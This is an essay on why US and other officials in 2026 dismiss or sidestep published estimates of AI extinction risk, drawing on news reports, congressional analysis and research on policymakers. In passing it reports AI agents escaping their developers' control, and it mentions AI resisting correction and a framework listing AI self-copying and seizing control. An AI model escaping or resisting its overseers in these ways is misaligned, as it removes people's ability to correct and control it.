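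Large AI companies might gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so it is reasonable to ask who gains from a warning. But the estimates are much older than the 2026 campaign. AI Impacts' median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. That doesn't rule out a political motive, but Sacks offered no evidence of one in his reported remarks.

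Sacks's better argument is that companies which truly believe AI is moving too fast can slow down without asking Washington to restrain their competitors. But a company's failure to slow down doesn't prove that its concern is insincere, because if it slows down alone, it loses business while its rivals carry on creating the same danger. A company that fears AI and one that only claims to might both keep going and ask for rules that bind everybody.

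Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, repeated this argument but acknowledged the danger, though he gave no numerical estimate of it. He said he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", implying that nobody yet knows what to do. He warned against rushing into rules that Congress doesn't yet understand, and wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet as soon as possible.

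Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the only reason in these exchanges that describes how a disaster might be avoided. He told a defence conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He attributed Coxon's post to fear of data centres and "fear of change". According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), another Bloomberg report, he added that the free market, industry-wide collaboration and engagement with the government could mitigate the harms.

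This is the right type of argument, because those three things would lower the probability of disaster if they worked, but it is very thin. The market gives companies some reason to avoid products that harm their customers, but it can also reward the company that releases a powerful model first. In his reported remarks, Michael doesn't explain how any of the three would stop an AI system that was resisting correction.

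Michael was not a neutral judge of a warning from Anthropic, because he had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company over safeguards on military use. When the talks broke down, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Michael does not dismiss every danger from AI, though. TechCentral.ie earlier placed him and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, among the administration's "AI hawks". They wanted tighter restrictions on models like Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, because they feared that China or other rivals would misuse them. Michael seems to worry about misuse but not at all about extinction. That position is consistent, and "downplay" doesn't describe it very well.

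### The reported split inside the administration

Other senior officials were more worried than Trump's posts suggested. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed open to regulation, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government not to interfere. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) takes this account from The Atlantic.

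Al Bayan's *ترامب يرى «دجاجة تبيض ذهباً»* (2026), an Arabic retelling of a long New York Times report, reports that Wiles had set up an informal group that year to consider the risks from more powerful models, with Bessent as a leading member. Both feared, among other things, that hackers using AI could break into major financial institutions and threaten the world economy. After some AI agents escaped their developers' control in the summer, even some of the administration's keenest supporters of AI conceded that several dangers looked more realistic, including biological threats and attacks on nuclear command systems. Senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

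Most of these worries concern catastrophic risk, not extinction. An official can think extinction is a fantasy and still think an attack on the banks is likely enough to plan for. The two sides were therefore at least partly judging different events, and their split doesn't show that Wiles or Bessent accepted anything like Hubinger's figure. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had described the same concern in June, when Bessent's worry about what Mythos might do to the financial sector persuaded Wiles to help reopen talks with Anthropic.

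People who had discussed the subject privately with Trump told the New York Times that he worried a slowdown in the AI boom would crash the markets and cause a recession. That concern is about the economic effects of acting on the warnings and has no bearing on whether they are true.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to influence the outcome. The balance they describe has also changed because Wiles is no longer chief of staff. She was one of the two most senior people whom reporters had identified as open to regulation, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" over the preceding eight months.

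### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's position softened during the autumn, though less than some headlines implied. In late September he still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this even with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. On 29 September he met AI executives and called for "tremendous self-regulation", according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026). The companies signed a voluntary accord with him the same day, and in early October he announced a federal task force on AI.

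In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

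The president has moved from dismissing AI's risks to acknowledging that there are some to manage, though it is unclear which ones he means. He doesn't withdraw the claim that extinction is a hoax in any of these later statements, or give a probability. The change on the record is in his view of what to do, from no guardrails besides himself to some guardrails that don't give up much ground to China. He could have changed that view without changing his estimate of the danger, for instance to reassure voters or because the companies had asked for it.

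### Members of Congress who raised the danger

Within days, several legislators from both parties treated the September warnings as serious. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, urged Washington to wake up to the threat. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked Johnson to call a special session. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, said legislators were drafting a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was investigating what he called AI's "existential risk". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, went furthest and wanted to ban superintelligence.

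Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said that an appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to ease the pace had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up.

Others had spoken up well before September. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published on the website of Rep. Dave Min, who took part, describes a House subcommittee roundtable on AI and American power held on 16 April 2026. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

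Crane had asked a yes-or-no question, about belief "in any way". In the published account, nobody asked the panel how likely destruction was or gave a figure. The other legislators mostly raised more immediate problems, including AI pornography that uses real people's likenesses, chatbots handling sensitive government data, and AI's energy use. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire", and had no faith that Congress would set up sensible guardrails in time.

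### How many members of Congress take it seriously?

Quotations like these are easy to cherry-pick. The broadest attempt to avoid that is *What Washington Says About AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which analyzes public statements on AI by every sitting member of Congress. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements. A second model, GPT-4o, then used those statements to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China.

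The search found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members of Congress, about 28% of the total. Only "roughly 20" members appeared to take AGI seriously. The published list has 21 names and notes what worries each of them.

| Main concern in public statements | Democrats and independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Sanders, Blumenthal, Foster, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz, Lieu, Beyer, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | Hawley, Moran |
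| Safety in part, or unclear | Murphy | Rounds, Crenshaw |
| Little or no safety concern; mostly losing a race with China | Slotkin | Crawford, Guthrie, Westerman, Mace, Burlison, Ricketts |

A third of the members who think very powerful AI is coming worry mainly that China will get it first. Nancy Mace, for example, said that if the United States fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Politicians who expect powerful AI evidently don't all fear the same danger, and in this small group the split follows party lines fairly closely. Nine of the eleven members in the first row are not Republicans, while six of the seven in the last row are.

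Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. Lieu has acknowledged that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Beyer comes closest to answering the sceptics' arguments, since he mentions the claims that AGI is very far off and that people can "always unplug it". He replied that he didn't want "to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". His reply is about the sceptics' attitude and doesn't show that they are wrong. Field's two camps of experts disagree about the unplugging claim.

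The analysis relies on noisy scores from a language model, and its author checked only some of them by hand. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a member has never spoken on the subject. The list also predates the September warnings and doesn't include Kelly or Luna. The figure of about 20 is best treated as a rough count of members who were speaking publicly about AGI before the events of 2026, and it is probably too low now.

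### Other governments and the United Nations

Officials outside the United States have mostly acknowledged the risk without putting a number on it. The European Commission called for global rules the same week that Trump said he had no concerns. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned of "unprecedented risks" on the day of the "hoax" posts. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

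Britain has emphasized security. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, with a focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks. The change shows that the government takes catastrophic misuse seriously but reveals little about its view of extinction risk.

Chinese officials have warned about AI's dangers, although Trump wrote on 14 September that Xi had announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". The day before Trump's post, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI endangers China's national security. His examples were American models whose hacking abilities could threaten China's critical infrastructure, so the danger he described was a foreign attack. An earlier official document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*,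 which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, goes further. It lists the possibility that AI systems will acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans, but gives no probability. Both texts are hard to reconcile with the American argument that China would never slow down because it sees no danger.

### Who has used a number?

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until January 2025, is one of the few senior officials to have publicly stated a p(doom). She put hers at 15% in an interview, but without a definition, a deadline or an explanation, so she engaged with the question only partially. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also published estimates, but he did so as a researcher.

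Critics are therefore largely right that officials don't engage with the estimates, but this is true of nearly all officials. Sanders, Hawley and Guterres want action, but their reported statements don't discuss the surveys, and neither do Trump's. Sceptical officials also haven't used evidence that would help them. They could quote the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, which is far below Hubinger's figure, note that it dates from 2022, and argue that it deserves more weight than the opinions of people inside AI companies. None of the officials whose dismissals are described here did this, which suggests that inconvenience alone doesn't explain why officials avoid the estimates.

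### Do public statements show what officials believe?

Officials' public statements about AI risk match their beliefs and actions only loosely. A policy worker's comment on *What Washington Says About AGI* warns that a politician can sincerely voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using each bill's flaws as an excuse. The reverse can happen too. Trump was calling the danger a hoax in the same weeks that senior members of his administration were meeting to plan for parts of it. An official who privately thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster might say "no concerns" to avoid frightening investors, or "existential risk" to get attention, and listeners could not infer the 5% from either phrase.

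Surveys are better evidence of what officials think than public statements, because the answers don't have to serve a political purpose. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to benefit innovation and infrastructure. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most supported government oversight, though a majority of Republicans did so only in the second survey.

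Those answers are three years old and come from people who don't run national AI policy. Nobody appears to have published a survey in which ministers or national legislators estimate the probability of a clearly defined AI catastrophe by a specific date. Until someone does, claims that officials privately agree with the researchers, or privately dismiss their concerns, will rest on anecdotes and leaks.

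## Why do many officials set the estimates aside?

Hardly any officials, whether they worry about AI risk or dismiss it, publicly discuss the published estimates. Some may have studied the figures and found them too unreliable to use. There are at least six other possible explanations. Which one is right matters because a briefing may change the mind of an official who has never heard of the estimates, but will do little to persuade one who knows them and cares more about beating China.

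The evidence for these explanations is mostly indirect, consisting of campaigners' accounts, election results, records of meetings, and experiments on officials who were judging something other than AI. But the explanations lead to different predictions about who will change position and when.

### Too little time and knowledge

Legislators deal with dozens of subjects and have few staff to help them. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so few offices have anyone with time to research AI.

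García Martínez gave these briefings for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop companies from developing superintelligent AI. One in three of the parliamentarians briefed agreed to support its campaign publicly. But García Martínez began by looking for members interested in AI, and those who accepted a 45-minute briefing were probably more curious about it than those who ignored the emails. Parliament as a whole may therefore be even less familiar with the subject than the 80–85% figure suggests, and a briefing would probably win over fewer than one in three of all members.

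By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. That count comes from an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They put the success rate at about 48.5% among politicians who weren't already supporters before a meeting. The evaluation isn't independent, because both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft.

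A member who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign the statement, because it doesn't commit anyone to a probability. It reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives want extinction risk to be a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs went further and proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency.

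The briefings also showed why an official might dismiss the risk outright. García Martínez advises campaigners who hear "That won't happen" to ask why. One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop it from developing an AI system with unacceptable risks, and an official who believes this has no reason to consult a survey of AI researchers.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the dismissals in Washington, because David Sacks and Emil Michael both dealt with AI as part of their jobs. If ignorance were the main reason officials set the estimates aside, the best-informed officials should be the most concerned, and briefings should change minds in every party. ControlAI's supporters do come from several parties, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have signed just from reading the news.

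### Voters may not reward prevention

A politician who prevents a disaster spends public money now and has nothing visible to show for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward prevention anyway in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,100 counties. The president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the vote.

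They also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1% increase cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in a single election cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Because the protection lasts longer than one cycle, they put the full benefit at about $15 per dollar after allowing for interest and depreciation. Yet the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

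Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters might favor relief over preparedness. Relief often reaches people as direct payments, soon after a publicized event. Preparedness mostly buys shared protection, which may not be needed until the president has left office, and voters can't see the damage it prevented. This last problem would be severe for AI safety rules, since nobody could point to a catastrophe that didn't happen. Extinction differs from floods, however, because there would be no relief to hand out afterwards and no election at which to punish the people who had failed to act.

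Later research disputes the idea that voters don't want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and did not ask people what they wanted. In their own 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% preferred the reverse. Prevention remained more popular after respondents had read arguments for both sides, and a majority of Trump voters also favoured it. People can tell a pollster they support prevention without giving anything up, but the team also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass about as often as other ballot measures.

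Both findings could be right if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Politicians may not advertise it because they think voters don't care. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. The voting pattern Healy and Malhotra found may therefore arise as much because politicians misjudge voters as because voters are short-sighted.

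American voters worry about AI. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects polls from September 2026. In one, 63% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In another, 60% wanted to slow AI development to make it safe, even if China got ahead. But AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered most to voters, about level with crime, and politicians can safely neglect even a widely shared worry if few people vote on it.

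Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer psychological reasons why talk of extinction hasn't led to sustained public campaigning. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect the danger to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern than messages about extinction. Their paper predates the September warnings by ten months, and those warnings reached a far larger audience than earlier ones.

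If elections drive officials' positions, candidates in close races should move first, and towards whatever voters are angriest about. There is some evidence of both. Hashim and colleagues name Senator Susan Collins and the Senate candidate Mike Rogers as Republicans in tight races who departed from Trump's message. *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026) reports that Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, a strong Trump supporter also in a tight race, reversed his position and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits for data centres. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a poll that month in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centres. But people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, so Abbott's reversal is weak evidence of concern about extinction.

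### Rivalry with China, growth and lobbying

An official can believe that AI is dangerous and still put something else first. Basu describes a view of AI that suits Trump's instincts almost perfectly, in which the United States is winning a race with China, companies are building data centres and power plants, the stock market is booming, and technology leaders are competing for the president's attention. In September, Trump told Americans not to "kill the golden goose" (Roytburg, 2026).

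These goals conflict only with measures that would slow AI down or make it more expensive. Officials who put them first are therefore likely to accept precautions that have little effect on speed or expense, such as voluntary testing, and resist more burdensome ones. They are also likely to become more willing to accept limits if China agrees to the same ones. Lack of knowledge wouldn't lead to either pattern.

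Officials' goals can also affect their beliefs. An official who would have to give up an economic boom if the warnings were true has a motive to decide that the warnings are false. It is hard to tell this motive apart from a ranking of priorities, but an official who only ranks the danger below the race with China has no need to call it a hoax.

Lobbying could strengthen these goals by determining whom officials hear from. In the UK, lgonza and a co-author counted 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology between late 2024 and the end of 2025, about five a week. Industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined. Several of the parliamentarians García Martínez met said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits,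 and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so these figures don't prove that the companies changed any decisions. Some AI companies also don't want governments to ignore the danger. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Within days, Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. If he had been following the leading developers' wishes, we would expect him to have taken it seriously.

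Other parts of the industry, such as chipmakers and investors, stand to lose money from a slowdown, so their influence remains a plausible reason officials set the estimates aside. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took Trump's phone call at that week's technology conference. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as remarkably durable.

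The effect of campaign money is harder to judge, because donors tend to support candidates who already agree with them. The money also doesn't all support one side. Hashim and colleagues report that a political action committee funded by Trump attacked a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centres while Trump was condemning opposition to them. The people running the committee seem to have paid more attention to voters than to the president's posts.

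### Distrust of the people giving the warning

Sacks suspected that the companies' call for regulation was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. JD Vance said, "if you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop." García Martínez encountered some UK parliamentarians who thought that technology executives were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment.

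Officials can sensibly discount a warning from someone who gains by giving it. If a company would warn of disaster whether or not it expected one, its warning contains no information, and an official should ignore it. The official should then keep whatever probability seemed right beforehand, because an uninformative warning isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

The usual reply is that people with no such stake give the same warning. García Martínez points to Yoshua Bengio, to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. Current staff sometimes go further than their employers. Altman said in September that "pacing" AI development did not mean stopping it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at Altman's company, OpenAI, warned that pacing alone would not adequately limit the long-term risk, which is hard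 to explain as part of a bid by the company for favourable regulation.

Academics and former employees do have some stake in their warnings. They can gain attention or research funding, and many have worked with the people who still run the companies, so their opinions aren't fully independent. But most of them wouldn't profit from rules that protect large AI companies against smaller ones, which is the specific accusation. Voters seem less suspicious than Trump's advisers. In one of the September polls, 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

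If distrust is the obstacle, the same warning should work better when it comes from someone the official trusts. García Martínez found that showing parliamentarians the list of people who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement was more effective than asserting the danger personally. That is one campaigner's experience, and no trial compared the two approaches. Trump, who accused Democrats of stoking the panic, might take a warning from allies such as Rogers more seriously than another survey of researchers.

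### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings want more regulation of AI, but for harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They fear that speculation will take up governments' limited attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the UK's House of Lords found that fears for human existence were exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

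*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the idea with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, how serious those outcomes would be, or both.

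The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. People rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

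The participants in these experiments were members of the public reading a few headlines, whereas the critics worry mainly about institutions. A government office can lose staff and money to a new priority even if everyone there remains just as concerned about the old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

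*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out three things that critics who call extinction talk a distraction would need to show. The supposed effects, such as more hype and investment, must be real, extinction talk must have caused them, and they must draw attention away from present harms. The causal claim is often weak. For instance, the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI than warnings of extinction. According to the paper, extinction talk could still be a distraction if it is very abstract and explicitly plays down current harms.

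Officials who set the estimates aside for this reason should want to regulate present harms. That may be true of the Lords committee, but the Trump administration has opposed AI regulation much more broadly.

### Trouble with numbers

Even officials who read the estimates with an open mind may misjudge them. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied people who attended workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. They each estimated how well a development programme would work and how likely various results were, then revised their answers after seeing new evidence.

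There is a standard formula for how much somebody should revise an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

The weight *k* is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 4, and a study reports a rise of 10 points. If the study is precise, with a variance of 1, *k* is 0.8 and the new estimate should be 8.4 points. If the study's variance is 12, *k* is 0.25 and the new estimate should be 4 points.

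Vivalt and Coville's participants distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results, and they changed their views more in response to good news than bad news. Together, these biases could make someone expect an effect almost 10% larger than the formula implies, and feel too sure of it. Officials were more certain than researchers to begin with, even though they knew less about the programmes, but the biases didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

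An official with the same habits would pay too little attention to the uncertainty in AI estimates. The forecasting tournament's 3% estimate for extinction has a very wide interval, but such an official might treat it much like a figure known to within a tenth of a percentage point. A preference for good news would also make low estimates more persuasive than high ones. The public debate shows no sign of this, since sceptical officials have ignored the low estimates too.

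Very large harms raise another problem. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) recruited senior federal employees from 22 US agencies and showed them descriptions of imaginary programmes. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it. The officials gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one.

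When a programme's impact doubled, the amount the officials were willing to spend on it rose by only about 26%. That is an elasticity of 0.33, compared with 1 if spending had risen in proportion to impact. Members of the public were even less sensitive, with an elasticity of 0.21.

Two simple aids raised the elasticity: showing officials two similar programmes side by side raised it by 0.26, and giving them a calculator that converted each programme's cost into an annual cost per person affected raised it by 0.20, even though they already had all the information needed to work this out. Some of the insensitivity may reflect what officials want, since launching any programme can be good for a career, but if that were the whole explanation, the aids shouldn't have made a difference.

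For AI, the effect could be very large. The smallest event that counts as a catastrophe in the forecasting tournament is 16 million times as deadly as the smallest one under California's SB 53. At an elasticity of 0.33, an official would value preventing it only about 240 times as much. Toma and Bell didn't test anything close to that range, so this calculation only illustrates how much officials might undervalue preventing the larger catastrophe.

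Security officials tend to be overconfident when they estimate probabilities themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

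The officials were mostly answering survey questions about current facts, quickly and from intuition. Their error rate on those questions can't be applied to an unprecedented event like extinction, so it doesn't show that a 10% risk is really 32%. Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to believe false statements, which could lead them to exaggerate threats. Overconfidence might therefore explain one official's certainty that disaster "won't happen", but it could equally explain another's certainty that it will.

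Officials are sometimes open to evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* reports an experiment in which political leaders of Brazilian municipalities wanted to see research on early-childhood programmes and changed their beliefs in response to it. That research measured effects on children's test scores, but no similar evidence exists about human extinction.

If trouble with numbers is the reason, both worried and unworried officials would set the estimates aside. That fits the public record better than the political explanations do, since even legislators who campaign on AI risk rarely mention a probability. Researchers could easily test this by showing officials the estimates for AI next to those for pandemics and nuclear war, in the same units, and seeing whether their priorities change.

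### Which explanations fit the autumn of 2026?

Between mid-September and mid-November, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting some guardrails. The task force he announced on 4 October includes Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

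| Explanation | What it predicts for the autumn | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Officials act after learning more | Senior officials had been planning guardrails for months before the "hoax" posts |
| Electoral incentives | Movement before the November midterms, with candidates in close races going first | Collins and Rogers broke with Trump in mid-September, and he softened from the end of that month |
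| Competing goals | Acceptance of cheap measures only | Trump accepted guardrails that wouldn't leave the US far behind China, and opposed "robust regulation" |
| Distrust of the companies | Officials tell companies to restrain themselves | The companies signed a voluntary accord, and Trump praised self-regulation |
| Concern for present harms | New rules on present harms instead | Trump continued to oppose robust regulation in general |
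| Trouble with numbers | Estimates play little part in either direction | None of Trump's reported statements used one |

Competing goals best explain why Trump didn't concede more. With each concession, he set a condition about China or refused strict rules. But he cared just as much about China and economic growth on 14 September, when he rejected guardrails altogether, so those goals can't explain why he changed his position.

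Elections are a better explanation for the timing. Members of Trump's party were already breaking ranks, and by early October the AI industry was preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress (Gold, 2026, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*). Trump also had more to lose after signing the accord. In *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, Basu (2026) argues that neither he nor the companies could now plausibly deny responsibility if things went wrong. However, AI was a low priority for most voters, and Trump was still talking about AI's "bad elements" on 19 November, after the midterms. His own officials may have persuaded him instead, since Hindustan Times had described a struggle among them to do so.

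Distrust of the companies helps explain why the accord was voluntary. A voluntary accord relies on companies to restrain themselves, as Sacks and Vance had wanted. It also suited the president, who didn't want to slow the industry, so distrust may have given him a justification for a choice he would have made anyway.

The next year should help distinguish between these explanations. If votes were the main reason, the administration's interest in guardrails should fade until the next campaign. If rivalry with China matters most, Trump should accept stricter rules once Beijing agrees to comparable ones, regardless of the polls.

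## Are the estimates reliable enough to guide policy?

Officials may be right to ignore the published estimates, even if their own reasons for doing so are bad. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the fullest case for ignoring them. They object to governments using forecasts of human extinction, though not to academics making them or companies using them. Their reason is that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and they think nobody can explain where these probabilities come from.

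### Where a probability can come from

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, calculating from a theory or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for estimates of extinction risk from AI.

Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will crash from past accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city. That group is the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to find for political events, but they can exist. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unique in one sense but also another failed negotiation. For AI, forecasters have tried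 animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and there is no comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the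 assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than the asteroid ones, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

A reader commented under their essay that it is also unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI. It makes sense to ask how large the risk from asteroids is if nobody does anything, because asteroids move without human help. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making a good product.

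That leaves trust in the forecaster's judgement, and forecasters differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. One suggestion was that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

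This describes the figures fairly, but it doesn't show that they contain no information. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. There is also more evidence now than in 2024. The escape of AI agents from their developers' control in the summer of 2026 gave careful forecasters reason to revise their estimates, though there is no accepted rule for how much to revise them.

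### Can a track record settle it?

People can reasonably trust a forecaster who gives no reasons but is usually right. To measure this, researchers score each forecast once the outcome is known and then average the scores. Two rules are common:

- **Brier score** = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.
- **Logarithmic score** = the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

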